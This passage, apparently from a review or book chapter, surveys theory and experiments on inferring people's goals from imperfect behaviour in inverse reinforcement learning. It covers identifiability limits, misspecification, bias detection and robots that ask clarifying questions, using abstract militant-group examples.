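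The conjecture is easy to check in the invented example. The group's policy is the single word "attack". The false-belief explanation is clearly longer, because it needs a value for concessions, two mistaken probabilities and a rule for combining them. The fellowship explanation assigns 1 to attacking and 0 to negotiating, which is exactly the greedy pair's reward function, since that function rewards whatever the group does. An observer who preferred simpler explanations would therefore favour fellowship over false belief, whatever the truth, because the fellowship explanation copies the behaviour into the goal. A serious theory of fellowship must also predict, for instance, that members will drift away from violence when they find the same company elsewhere. This makes the theory testable but longer, and if the prediction failed, a determined defender could still attribute the failure to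 the planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to add assumptions that observation cannot supply, about which goals are likely or what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them, together with enough data, would allow a machine to infer the rest. They argue that people must already share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about what others want and when others are being foolish.

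## Proofs of what added assumptions and interventions can recover

The proof that any goal fits any behaviour applies to an observer who only watches and assumes nothing about the planner. Researchers have since worked out how much more an observer can infer by making assumptions about the planner, or by changing the demonstrator's circumstances and watching again. The gains can be large, but each depends on a condition that the observer must largely take on trust.

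### Choosing which explanations to allow

A normative assumption rules out some planner–reward pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with Alice's poker hand, supposing that the observer can read the program she runs. One program estimates from the cards how likely Alice is to win, and calls Bob's bet if the probability is above one half. Another estimates the same probability from Bob's behaviour, and calls if it is below one half. Both programs call in this hand, but the first looks like a way to win money and the second like a way to lose to Bob.

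This approach assumes that the structure of a decision process reveals its purpose. It works only if the quantity labelled "probability of winning" tracks the probability of winning, but nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain. Philosophers call this the symbol grounding problem.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider a machine that can drug or coerce a person into pursuing a new goal perfectly. Three explanations fit her behaviour. She may be rational throughout, with a goal that always included doing this new thing once coerced. The machine may have overridden her reason but happened to make her serve that same odd goal. Or she may still have her old goal, and the machine makes her act against it. Coercion works against her goal only in the third explanation. The bomber handcuffed to his steering wheel in Baghdad is a real case of this kind, and people reach the third explanation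 so quickly that they hardly notice they have assumed anything.

This method detects coercion by the reward it costs people, but ordinary mistakes also cost them reward. A machine designed only to maximize a person's reward function would therefore do better by taking control from anyone less than perfectly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their formalism does not yet include self-determination, which would need a separate assumption.

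A much stronger assumption makes the reward function unique. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) covers demonstrators who are noisily rational, with a known noise level and discount rate, and who take every action at least occasionally. Shaping is then the only remaining ambiguity, and the observer removes it by fixing an average of the rewards in each situation:

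Σ μ(*a*|*s*) *R*(*s*, *a*) = *g*(*s*).

The sum runs over the actions, and the observer chooses the weights μ and the value *g*. The simplest choice is to set the reward for one action, such as doing nothing, to zero everywhere. Exactly one reward function then fits.

If a group attacks 95 per cent of the time, β equals 1 and there are no later consequences, setting the value of negotiating to 0 fixes the value of attacking at about 3. Any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability can be explained this way, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the group is noisily rational. If the group isn't noisily rational, the method still returns a single reward function, but it may not be the group's.

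### Demonstrators who fall short by a known amount

An observer may be unable to describe how people go wrong but still be willing to say how badly. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, build on this idea. For each demonstrator *k* the observer declares a limit ε<sub>*k*</sub> on the reward that the demonstrator loses compared with the best possible behaviour. The feasible reward set contains every reward function that respects all the limits:

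{*R* : loss of demonstrator *k* under *R* ≤ ε<sub>*k*</sub>, for every *k*}.

To keep the limits comparable, Kim and colleagues require rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1.

In a simple example, two factions of a movement share a goal and choose between attacking and negotiating, whose rewards sum to 1. The first faction always attacks, and the observer is sure that this earns it at most 0.2 less than the best choice would. Negotiating is therefore worth at most 0.2 more than attacking, so attacking is worth at least 0.4. The second faction attacks half the time and loses at most 0.05. Its loss is half the difference between the two rewards, so that difference is at most 0.1, and attacking is worth between 0.45 and 0.55.

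These limits exclude two of the degenerate pairs. If attacking were worth 0 and negotiating 1, the first faction would lose 1 at every decision, and if attacking were worth 1 and negotiating 0, the second would lose 0.5. The limits still allow indifference, because nobody can make a mistake when both actions are worth 0.5. Kim and colleagues recognise this and need further criteria to choose a useful reward function from the set.

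Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set, and Kim and colleagues prove a condition that guarantees it shrinks. Let α be the share of the new demonstrator's behaviour that no earlier demonstrator showed, and let *n* be the number of different situation–action pairs already observed. The set shrinks if the new demonstrator's limit is below α/*n*. In the example, the second faction spends half its time on something new and *n* is 1, so α/*n* is 0.5, well above the faction's limit of 0.05.

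They also prove two bounds on the remaining error, measured as the most that truly optimal behaviour could lose under any reward function still in the set. One bound is small if some weighted average of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally. The other requires that, for every seriously wrong reward function, some demonstrator is already near its limit under a correct one and would exceed that limit under the wrong one. This second bound doesn't need a near-optimal demonstrator, and finitely many demonstrators can be enough. But the observer cannot check either condition directly, because both refer to optimal behaviour, which the observer has never seen.

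These results also depend on the limits being true and the goal being shared. A limit that is too tight removes the real goal from the set of possible goals. If one faction wants territory and the other wants seats in parliament, combining their limits may produce a goal that neither has. Abrahms's two articles in effect set limits of different sizes for militant groups.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

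People often make mistakes because they are still finding out what works. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries many genres of film before discovering that they like thrillers. The observer sees which films they chose but not how much they enjoyed each one.

They first assume only that the learner has no regret in the long run, meaning that the total reward lost grows more slowly than the number of decisions *T*, so the average loss falls towards zero. An observer can then find good actions by guessing that whatever the learner did last is best. If the learner loses at most *f*(*T*) in total, an observer who acts on these guesses loses at most 1 + *f*(*T*).

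In general, nothing more can be recovered. A learner who takes the same action every time has no regret if that action is worth 1 and the others nothing, and also has no regret if all the actions are worth the same. No method can tell these cases apart, so in the worst case the error in the inferred rewards stays large at every step. A militant group that has settled on bombing may have found that it works far better than the alternatives, or that all its options work equally well.

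Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a stronger result for a learner who is noisily rational about its current estimates of the rewards, provided that those estimates converge on the truth. The observer estimates the rewards from the logarithms of how often the learner has chosen each action so far. If the learner's total estimation error over *T* steps grows like √*T*, the observer's grows like √(*T* log *T*), so the observer's average error per step tends to zero. The bound is weaker when the learner almost never takes some action, because the observer then has little evidence about that action. It remains a conjecture that an observer can achieve similar guarantees for predicting the learner's eventual choice probabilities.

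The occasional mistakes provide the extra information, as they do with any noisily rational demonstrator, but the result depends mainly on the assumption that the learner's estimates become correct. A group whose leaders misinterpret every outcome will never satisfy that assumption.

### Wants, beliefs and new circumstances

Economists usually estimate what people want by assuming that they maximise expected reward given their beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of the Danish car market, where very high taxes on new cars had hardly varied. The researchers estimated drivers' preferences and simulated a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol. They found that most Danes would be better off, revenue from cars would rise and carbon emissions would fall. No historical comparison could have supported this forecast, but the forecast depends on the assumption about buyers'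 beliefs. If buyers misjudged running costs, the researchers could mistake that error for a preference.

Knowing the goal doesn't remove the problem. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* concerns an agent whose goal the observer knows, who always chooses what it thinks best, and who correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in familiar surroundings. The observer wants to know what it will do when someone fixes a variable at the value *z*. Write P<sub>*d*</sub>(*z*) for how often *z* occurs in familiar surroundings after decision *d*, and *Y*<sub>*d*</sub> for the average benefit when it does, on a scale from 0 to 1. With no other information about the case, the observer can rule out decision *d*\* if and only if some alternative *d* satisfies

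P<sub>*d*</sub>(*z*)*Y*<sub>*d*</sub> > P<sub>*d*\*</sub>(*z*)*Y*<sub>*d*\*</sub> + 1 − P<sub>*d*\*</sub>(*z*).

The left side uses the worst possible outcome for the alternative in every case where *z* did not occur naturally, and the right side uses the best possible outcome for *d*\*.

In the worked example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and doctors are about to give every patient a second drug that fixes blood pressure at a certain level. Two patients in five have that level naturally, and the first treatment helps all of them while the second helps half. The AI may believe that patients brought to this level by a drug will respond differently from those who had it already. It could therefore expect the first treatment to help as few as 0.4 of all patients and the second to help as many as 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the observer can rule out neither treatment. If nine patients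 in ten had the level naturally, and the first treatment still helped all of them and the second half, these figures would be 0.9 and 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55, and the observer could rule out the second treatment. Behaviour is therefore a better guide to new circumstances when they resemble ones that were already common.

### A biased user who looks unbiased

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) ask whether an observer can detect when a user's beliefs go permanently wrong. The user repeatedly chooses among *K* options, a set-up known as a multi-armed bandit. Option *k* succeeds with an unknown probability μ<sub>*k*</sub>. She follows a standard learning rule called Thompson sampling. In each round, she draws a success rate for each option from her current beliefs, chooses the option with the highest draw, and updates her beliefs on the result. The observer sees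 her choices but neither the results nor what she thinks they were.

A user with a fixed perceptual bias registers a real success as a success with probability *u*, and mistakes a failure for a success with probability *v*. Her perceived success rate for option *k* is therefore

ν<sub>*k*</sub> = *u*μ<sub>*k*</sub> + *v*(1 − μ<sub>*k*</sub>).

With *u* = 0.8 and *v* = 0.1, an option that really succeeds half the time seems to succeed with probability 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.45.

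**Theorem (passive non-identifiability).** If a user with this bias and true success rates μ starts with the same beliefs and uses the same learning rule as an unbiased user with true success rates ν, the two produce the same distribution of choices over any number of rounds.

Both users begin with the same beliefs, so they choose each option with the same probability. Whichever option they choose, each then records a success with probability ν<sub>*k*</sub>. They are therefore equally likely to arrive at any given set of beliefs, and the same argument applies to every later round. So no test based on choices alone can have an error rate below one half for both kinds of user. An observer who starts out 30 per cent sure that the user is biased will still be 30 per cent sure after a million rounds.

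Since ν<sub>*k*</sub> = *v* + (*u* − *v*)μ<sub>*k*</sub>, the bias makes the differences between options look smaller but preserves their ranking when *u* is greater than *v*. When *u* is less than *v*, it reverses the ranking. With *u* = 0.3 and *v* = 0.8, an option that succeeds 90 per cent of the time seems to the user to succeed 35 per cent of the time, while one that succeeds 10 per cent of the time seems to succeed 75 per cent of the time. The user will settle on the worse option, and an observer who assumed that her choices reflect her interests would wrongly infer that this option serves her better.

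Biechy and colleagues simulated choices over up to 800 rounds and gave 10,000 histories from each kind of user to two machine-learning classifiers and an approximation of the best possible rule. All three identified the user correctly about 50 per cent of the time. An observer who could also see the real results separated the users easily. Information about the world can therefore be enough to tell the users apart, even without any information about their minds. Such information often exists for militant groups, because outsiders can also count concessions, though they may disagree about what caused them.

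### Forcing failures

Biechy and colleagues also study confirmation bias, in which the distortion depends on what the user already believes. This user always registers a success. She registers a failure as a failure with probability at most

*C*(1 − *m*)<sup>*p*</sup>,

where *m* is the success rate she currently expects, *C* is positive and *p* is greater than 1. The surer she is that an option works, the less likely she is to notice it failing.

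Such a user has a positive probability of choosing an inferior option forever if her initial beliefs about the other options do not put too much weight on very high success rates. In one simulation with four options, the diagnostic option succeeded half the time and the best one 80 per cent of the time. Of 4,000 biased users, 1,824 got stuck on the diagnostic option. After 1,000 rounds, biased users had lost on average 17 times as much as unbiased ones.

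An observer who can interfere can use the same stubbornness to identify these users. The observer makes one option fail *m* times in a row and watches what the user chooses next. Suppose the user's initial belief is equivalent to having seen five successes and one failure. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user expects a success rate of 5/22, or 23 per cent, and will probably switch to another option. A user who has taken every failure for a success expects 21/22, or 95 per cent, and will probably stay with the same one.

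**Theorem (active identification).** If the user starts out confident enough and any bias she has is strong enough, then for any target error δ there is a finite number of forced failures after which her next choice reveals whether she is biased, with error at most δ.

For δ = 0.1, the formula gave 260 forced failures in one test case, but about 16 were enough in simulation. In a gentler version, the observer cannot dictate choices and intervenes only when the user picks the suspect option. That version took 27 rounds, but an unbiased user had only 9.6 failures on average because she soon stopped picking that option.

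The test case used an extreme bias, with *C* = 0.01 and *p* = 2, so a user who expects success five times in six notices about one failure in 3,600. The method also worked in simulation at *C* = 3, where she notices about one failure in twelve, although the theorem no longer guaranteed it. At *C* = 4, the gentler version did not reach the target within 600 rounds.

Forced failures do not always help identify the fixed perceptual bias. If *v* = 0, the biased user never mistakes a failure for a success, so she records each forced failure just as her unbiased double does, and the two remain indistinguishable. If *v* is above 0, their records differ, but nobody has proved which interventions will reliably identify the bias. It is also unknown whether passive observation can reveal confirmation bias.

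Biechy and colleagues then tested Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, in both roles. As a passive observer, it classified users with 49 to 51 per cent accuracy, no better than chance. When it was given a record of forced failures, its yes-or-no answers reached 68 per cent accuracy. Its confidence scores were much more informative, and at best ranked a biased user above an unbiased one 92 per cent of the time. As a user, the model always reported successes correctly, but it reported up to 35 per cent of failures as successes when a past record had led it to expect success. This resembles confirmation bias, though not the strong form in the theorem. With the fitted value of *C* = 36, the formula limits how often failures can be noticed only when expected success exceeds about 95 per cent, the highest level tested.

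The theorem assumes that both users want successes. If a government foiled one bombing after another and the group kept bombing, the test would classify the group's leaders as biased, even if they were unbiased and bombed for fellowship or to produce martyrs, whatever happened to the target. Biechy and colleagues stress that their guarantees hold only within the assumed class of models, which omits habits, strategic behaviour and changing goals, among other things. They also consider 16 consecutive failures far too disruptive for real users and say that fabricating results should be strictly prohibited.

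### Demonstrators who respond to an opponent

A militant group chooses targets partly according to how the state defends them. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) study this kind of contest as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds. Their main example is a ranger patrol facing poachers. The leader wants to learn the follower's rewards well enough to choose a good policy.

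Suppose police guard a market on a randomly chosen half of all days, and attackers must plan without knowing which. One attacker wants casualties, and values an attack at 4 if the market is unguarded and 0 if it is guarded. Another wants to die in a public attack, and values an attack at 2 whether or not the market is guarded. Both value an attack at 2 on average, so they attack equally often, and even a century of records under this schedule would not distinguish them. If police guard the market every day, the value of an attack falls to 0 for the first attacker and stays at 2 for the second.

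Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games no single leader policy, however long the leader keeps to it, yields enough information to guarantee a nearly optimal policy with probability above one half. A leader who varies the policy can do much better. Their algorithm chooses policies that will be informative about the follower's rewards, and after *K* rounds its loss is roughly proportional to 1/√*K*, so halving the loss takes about four times as many rounds. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the hardest games.

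These guarantees assume a noisily rational follower who knows the leader's policy and responds to it afresh each time. Poachers may come close to fitting this description. But a militant group that suspected a test could attack to mislead the police, in which case its behaviour would reflect what it wanted them to believe. Such experiments would also sometimes require the police to leave the market less protected than they think best.

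### How far a wrong assumption can lead

Every positive result so far assumes something about the demonstrator that will be at least slightly false. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) gave the first general analysis of how far a demonstrator can depart from the standard models before the inference goes wrong. The analysis treated two reward functions as either equivalent or not, so it could not distinguish a small error from a disastrous one.

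In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) consider actions that vary continuously, as in steering a car. They prove that for any data and any assumed model, there could be a real demonstrator who differs arbitrarily little from the model, yet for whom the squared error in the inferred rewards exceeds half of its largest possible value. Their proof has the demonstrator depart from the model at exactly the points in the data, which is unlikely in practice.

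Hong and colleagues' bound on the error in the inferred reward requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, raising the reward for chocolate must never make someone who already prefers it switch to vanilla. Under this condition, the expected squared error is at most 2/*c* times the average difference between the assumed and true behaviour, where *c* measures how strongly the condition holds, so a more accurate model of people guarantees a tighter bound. But Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates the condition, and they also assume that the data single out one reward function.

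Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, drop both restrictions and reach much more pessimistic conclusions. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when the orders are opposite. They prove that if the assumed behaviour changes continuously with the rewards, as it does under noisy rationality, two reward functions can produce arbitrarily similar behaviour even when the distance between them is arbitrarily close to 1.

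Opposite goals can produce almost the same behaviour when a group is nearly indifferent. If attacking is worth 0.01 more than negotiating, a noisily rational group with β = 1 attacks 50.25 per cent of the time. If it is worth 0.01 less, the group attacks 49.75 per cent of the time. Even with 40,000 observed choices, the standard error would be as large as the deviation from 50 per cent. An observer who gets the sign wrong does such a group little harm, because it is so nearly indifferent, but the distance measure ignores the size of the stakes.

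Errors about the discount rate are harder to dismiss. Suppose that a group gains 990 at once by seizing a town and then loses 10 in every later period. With a discount rate of 0.99, the discounted losses total 990, so the group is indifferent to seizing the town. An observer who assumes a rate of 0.98 calculates losses of only 490 and a net gain of 500. This observer will see the group's indifference and wrongly conclude that it cannot have these rewards.

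Skalse and Abate prove that this happens for any error in the discount rate, however small, because the immediate gains and later costs can be arbitrarily large. The inferred reward function can then be at least 0.5 from the true one. The same holds for any error in the assumed effects of actions, including the observer's mistakes about what the demonstrator believes. But under noisy rationality, an error in β does no harm, because it multiplies all the rewards by the same number and so preserves their order.

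These are worst cases over all reward functions. An observer would be much safer if they could rule out reward functions in which later losses exactly cancel huge gains. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the possible reward functions in some way like this, but the restriction must not exclude the true ones, so it is another assumption about what people want.

More recently, Kim and colleagues showed that the standard methods can also fail with several imperfect demonstrators. They constructed data for which their own error bound is arbitrarily small, while the error of a method based on noisy rationality stays above a fixed size, even though that method allows each demonstrator a different noise level. They proved the same for a method that ranks demonstrators from best to worst.

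## Machine-learning experiments with imperfect demonstrators

Worst-case proofs do not establish how large the error will be in an ordinary case, so researchers have tried to measure it by experiment. They choose a demonstrator with a known goal and a known fault, give its behaviour to a program that infers rewards, and check how closely the inferred reward matches the goal. Most researchers use simulated demonstrators because they know the true goal when they have written the reward function themselves.

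### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a program that allows for two common faults, false beliefs and giving in to temptation. They modelled temptation by hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + *kd*, where *d* is the delay and *k* sets the strength of the discount. With *k* = 1 and delays in days, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. Thirty days earlier, the same two payments are worth 3.2 and 3.4, so the person plans to wait for the larger one but abandons that plan when the day comes.

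In the experimental task, a person walks to lunch across a small grid with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. One walker takes the shortest route towards the cafe but goes into a donut shop on the way, as a naive planner who does not foresee temptation would. Another walker takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop and reaches the cafe. A sophisticated planner, who knows they would be tempted, would do this.

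The program tries many combinations of tastes, beliefs about which shops are open, discount strength, foresight and random noise, and weights each by how well it predicts the route. It can retain several explanations at once. For example, if the noodle shop is closed, the longer route may mean that the walker wanted noodles and did not know about the closure.

In the main test, a walker ate donuts on two occasions out of three and went to the cafe on the other. The program assigned a 59 per cent probability to the walker preferring the cafe. A version that left out temptation inferred a preference for donuts and attributed the cafe visit to random error. The 59 per cent figure rose when Evans and colleagues lowered the program's prior probability of large random errors, so the result depended partly on an assumption about how the walker plans.

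Nobody could say what these invented walkers preferred, so the researchers compared the program with human judges. Of 50 people who saw the three walks, 54 per cent thought the walker preferred the cafe, which is compatible with an even split given the margin of error of 7 points.

The judges' explanations also depended on their background knowledge. Among 120 people who had seen earlier visits to the cafe and knew that the walker had the facts right, temptation was the most popular explanation. Another 71 people, who saw much the same routes without this information, wrote more often about false beliefs or simple tastes. The program ranked the explanations similarly in that case. Its inferences therefore somewhat resemble those people make about a familiar errand, but people could be wrong too, and Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority.

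### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

Evans and colleagues had to tell their program which faults to look for. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a program could learn the faults from data. They simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator in random 14-by-14 mazes, each with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. One demonstrator was optimal. Five had biases: the naive and sophisticated planners from the lunch task, one who looked only a few steps ahead, one who underestimated the risk of slipping off course and one who overestimated it. The other six were noisy versions of these.

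A neural network served as the planner, taking a maze and a reward function and returning behaviour. In one method, the network learned how the demonstrator plans from 7,000 mazes with known rewards, and the program then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. Another method used no known rewards. It started with a network that planned almost optimally, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together to fit the behaviour. Shah and colleagues scored each method by the share of the maximum possible reward that a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred rewards. They also tested how well each method predicted the demonstrator's moves after the walls changed.

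| How the program modelled the planner | Reward recovered, average of all 12 demonstrators | Reward recovered, optimal demonstrator | Moves predicted, optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal planning | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Network that assumes noisy rationality | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Network learned from mazes with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Network learned from a near-optimal start | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
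| Network learned without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact calculation that assumes near-optimal planning | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

Learning the bias beat both standard assumptions on average. But with neither known rewards nor a near-optimal start, the program recovered almost none of the reward, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem suggests it would. Yet in that condition it predicted the moves better than any other method. The exact calculation recovered nearly all the reward but predicted only a quarter of the moves. Several moves are often equally good in a maze, which lowers every method's prediction score. Even so, the contrast is a reason not to judge an inferred goal by how well it predicts behaviour, even in new surroundings.

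Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's inaccuracy reduced performance more than learning the bias improved it, because exact planning did so much better with the optimal demonstrator. But exact planning had the advantage only when the demonstrators were consistent. It also did well with the biased demonstrators who made no random errors, but with the noisy version of the optimal demonstrator it recovered only 8.7 per cent, and its overall average fell below those of both successful learning methods.

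Both successful methods also assume that a demonstrator has the same bias in every maze. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people probably use different rules of thumb for different tasks.

### Mistakes that reveal more than good decisions

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, used exact Bayesian inference instead of a neural network, so that the network's errors would not obscure the effect of the demonstrator's errors. They ran it in 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible reward functions. Their simulated demonstrators overestimated their control over events, expected good or bad luck, weighed losses more heavily than gains, cared only about the best moment of an experience, or did not plan far enough ahead, among other faults. The observer knew which fault the demonstrator had and how strong it was.

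Chan and colleagues found that an observer could learn more from an irrational demonstrator than from a rational one, though they had expected rational behaviour to be the most informative. With 30 observed steps, this was true at some strength of every fault except the distorted weighing of gains and losses.

A driving simulation shows how this can happen. A driver who plans well ahead merges between two cars whether or not they like speed, because overtaking is a bad idea either way. A short-sighted driver goes off the road to pass the car in front if they like speed enough, and otherwise merges. The observer considered four possible reward functions, so a blind guess would give the true one a probability of 25 per cent. Watching a driver with the longest planning horizon left that probability at 25 per cent, while a medium horizon raised it to about 44 per cent and the shortest to about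 50 per cent (these are geometric means, converted from the published scores).

This advantage disappears if the observer assumes the wrong fault. When Chan and colleagues' observer assumed noisy rationality, it sometimes made such poor inferences that it would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial beliefs. In one example, a short-sighted demonstrator walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond its planning horizon. The observer concludes that the larger reward cannot be worth much more.

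The observer did not need a perfect model, though. An observer who knew the type of fault but not its strength often did better than one who assumed noisy rationality, and so did one who assumed a slightly different form of short-sightedness from the demonstrator's. These results are more encouraging than Shah and colleagues' for an observer who can at least identify the main fault. Chan and colleagues also suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they teach robots, but this would require the demonstrators' cooperation.

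### A test with human pilots

Hong and colleagues varied the observer's error gradually, whereas Chan and colleagues mostly compared correct models of the demonstrator with incorrect ones. In Hong and colleagues' simulated mazes, the demonstrator either underestimated its 30 per cent chance of moving in an unintended direction or gave too little weight to later rewards. The error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the gap between the demonstrator's assumed and actual behaviour.

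They then used Lunar Lander, a video game in which a player steers a spacecraft down to a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's horizontal position from the flight. Ten people played, and the researchers trained a program to imitate their pooled flights. The players tended not to account properly for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. An observer who assumed they were expert pilots could easily think they were aiming for the place where they crashed.

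Hong and colleagues changed the observer's model in steps, from one of an expert pilot to one that imitated the real players, and the error in the inferred position of the landing pad fell as the model improved. This suggests that even rough improvements in models of people are worth making, although the theory of misspecification shows that a better model is not guaranteed to reduce the error. The problem was also unusually simple, with only one unknown number. The researchers had placed the pad themselves, so they could tell a bad landing from a good landing somewhere else. They assumed that the players wanted to land on it, so they would have counted anyone who crashed on purpose as a poor pilot.

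### Recent models of faults and preferences

Later work models more kinds of fault at once or looks for new ones. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) estimate which objects a driver overlooks. They tested their method in real traffic scenes recorded by the driverless-car company Waymo, but the drivers whose attention they inferred were trained programs.

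*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) studied language models as demonstrators. The models played three games in which self-interest can conflict with the common good: paying into a shared fund, avoiding a collective loss, and using a shared resource. The researchers gave the models 24 personas, such as someone who cares strongly about the environment.

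Abels and colleagues fitted players' preferences for their own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality and the environment. At the same time, they fitted several faults: discounting later consequences, sometimes looking only one step ahead, choosing imprecisely, repeating earlier actions and choosing at random. If they had left out these faults, a player who failed to think ahead might have looked selfish.

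The combined model predicted new choices better than versions that assumed optimal planning. A model fitted to one game also helped predict play in the others, but preferences estimated from 15 established tests, most of them from behavioural economics, did not consistently predict what the same language models did in the games. The preferences inferred from the games broadly matched the personas but differed in specific ways that varied between models and games.

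When the inferred goal doesn't match the persona, the language model may not have adopted the goal in its instructions, or the inference may have gone wrong. Accurate prediction cannot settle which, as the mazes showed. In Abels and colleagues' planner, a player always leans towards outcomes it values more highly, however clumsily, which rules out from the start the possibility that the player is bad at pursuing the opposite goal.

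### Robots that ask

An observer can also learn about people's goals by asking them questions. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe a robot arm that learns to carry a cup of coffee across a table. Someone guides the arm by hand, keeping the cup upright but passing a laptop at varying distances. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy with the cup to think about it.

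Their model gives each feature of the task, such as the distance to the laptop, a weight θ for how much the person cares about it and a factor β for how reliably the demonstrations reflect that preference. Only the product βθ affects the behaviour. If the product is zero, the person may not care (θ = 0) or may not have paid attention (β = 0), and more demonstrations of the same kind cannot distinguish the two.

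The robot therefore looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations. A language model first removes any feature that a typical person would consider irrelevant to the task. The robot then reports that it is uncertain about, for example, the distance to the laptop, and requests new demonstrations with that in mind. It learns about the laptop from the new demonstrations and about everything else from the old ones.

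Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. On a scale from 0 to 1, the robot's performance rose by 0.021 on average when it named the feature, fell by 0.018 when it asked for more demonstrations without explanation, and fell by 0.016 when it first showed participants what it had learned so far. Watching the robot's behaviour often led them to correct the wrong feature.

Most of the measured gain came from how the program used the new demonstrations. When Merker and colleagues gave all the demonstrations equal weight, performance fell by 0.017 after a feature was named. When they applied the special weighting to all three conditions, the differences between the conditions were no longer statistically significant. They argue that this weighting is justified only when the robot has directed the person's attention to the feature. Participants reported concentrating on it, but the result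 depends on those reports being accurate.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a later paper by the same team, describes a robot that shows a person two possible movements and asks which one they prefer. The robot chooses the pair that should reveal the most about the neglected features. In simulation, it performed 13.0 per cent better than a robot using the standard method after five questions, and 11.3 per cent better after ten. The largest gain in any single set-up was 30.8 per cent, after four questions.

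In a study with twelve participants, focusing on the neglected features improved what the robot learned, and so did telling people which feature to consider. Combining the two helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Telling people which feature to consider also made the questions easier to answer.

In the simulations, learning from such narrow questions sometimes stalled or got worse after the early ones if the person considered only the neglected feature. Answers about the distance to a bystander do not show how much of that distance the person would give up to keep the cup upright. One participant was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others. A goal consists largely of such trade-offs, so an observer who asks about one aim at a time can learn that each matters without learning what the person would choose when those aims conflict.

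Questions also take up people's time. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes a household assistant that compares the expected benefit of asking with that of acting at once. In the case of the man who misses his pill every Tuesday, suppose the assistant thinks it 70 per cent likely that he forgets. If the right response is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, reminding him is worth 0.7 on average. A truthful answer would let the assistant choose correctly every time, so asking adds 0.3, and the assistant should ask if the burden of interrupting him is less than that. If he would give the same answer whether or not he forgets, asking adds nothing.

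The assistant has to estimate how well each plan would satisfy the user, so it writes a plan from a summary of the user's apparent preferences, simulates the result and has a proxy judge score it. If the judge is wrong about what the user wants, the assistant may not ask the question that would have corrected the error.

### No independent record of what people want

Chan and colleagues explain that they used simulations because testing an inference method on real people would require knowing each person's true reward function. Experimenters could ask people directly, but people can be wrong about themselves or give the answer that sounds best. Working out the reward function from a person's other choices would require a theory of how people choose, and if that theory shares a mistake with the method, the test will confirm the mistake.

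Suppose researchers ask the donut-eating walker where he prefers to eat, and he names the vegetarian cafe because it sounds healthier. A program that treats donuts as a temptation would infer the same preference, even though he may prefer donuts.

Each experiment therefore uses something else in place of a record of the person's goals.

| Study | Demonstrators | What stood in for the true goal | What the observer knew or assumed |
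|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | Invented walkers | Other people's judgements | A short list of possible faults |
| Shah and colleagues | Simulated | Rewards set by the experimenters | One bias across all mazes, and either known rewards in some of them or near-optimal planning |
| Chan and colleagues | Simulated | Rewards set by the experimenters | The fault and its strength, at least in the most favourable tests |
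| Hong and colleagues | Simulated, and 10 people | In the human test, a landing pad placed by the experimenters | Everything about the goal except one number |
| Abels and colleagues | Language models | Written personas | Four possible preferences and a list of faults |
| Merker and colleagues (both robot studies) | Simulated, and 12 people in each study | Four aims that the participants were told | The relevant features and, in the human tests, which one needed attention |

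Giving people a goal, as Hong and colleagues and Merker and colleagues did, is a sensible compromise because it lets researchers see real human errors and still score the result. But participants may also want to finish quickly, look competent or avoid straining an arm, and the scoring counts any effect of these wishes as error. Such studies show whether a program can recover a goal that someone has accepted for half an hour. They are weaker evidence about goals people already have, particularly those they hide or do not fully understand.

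### Could the assumptions hold for an unfamiliar demonstrator?

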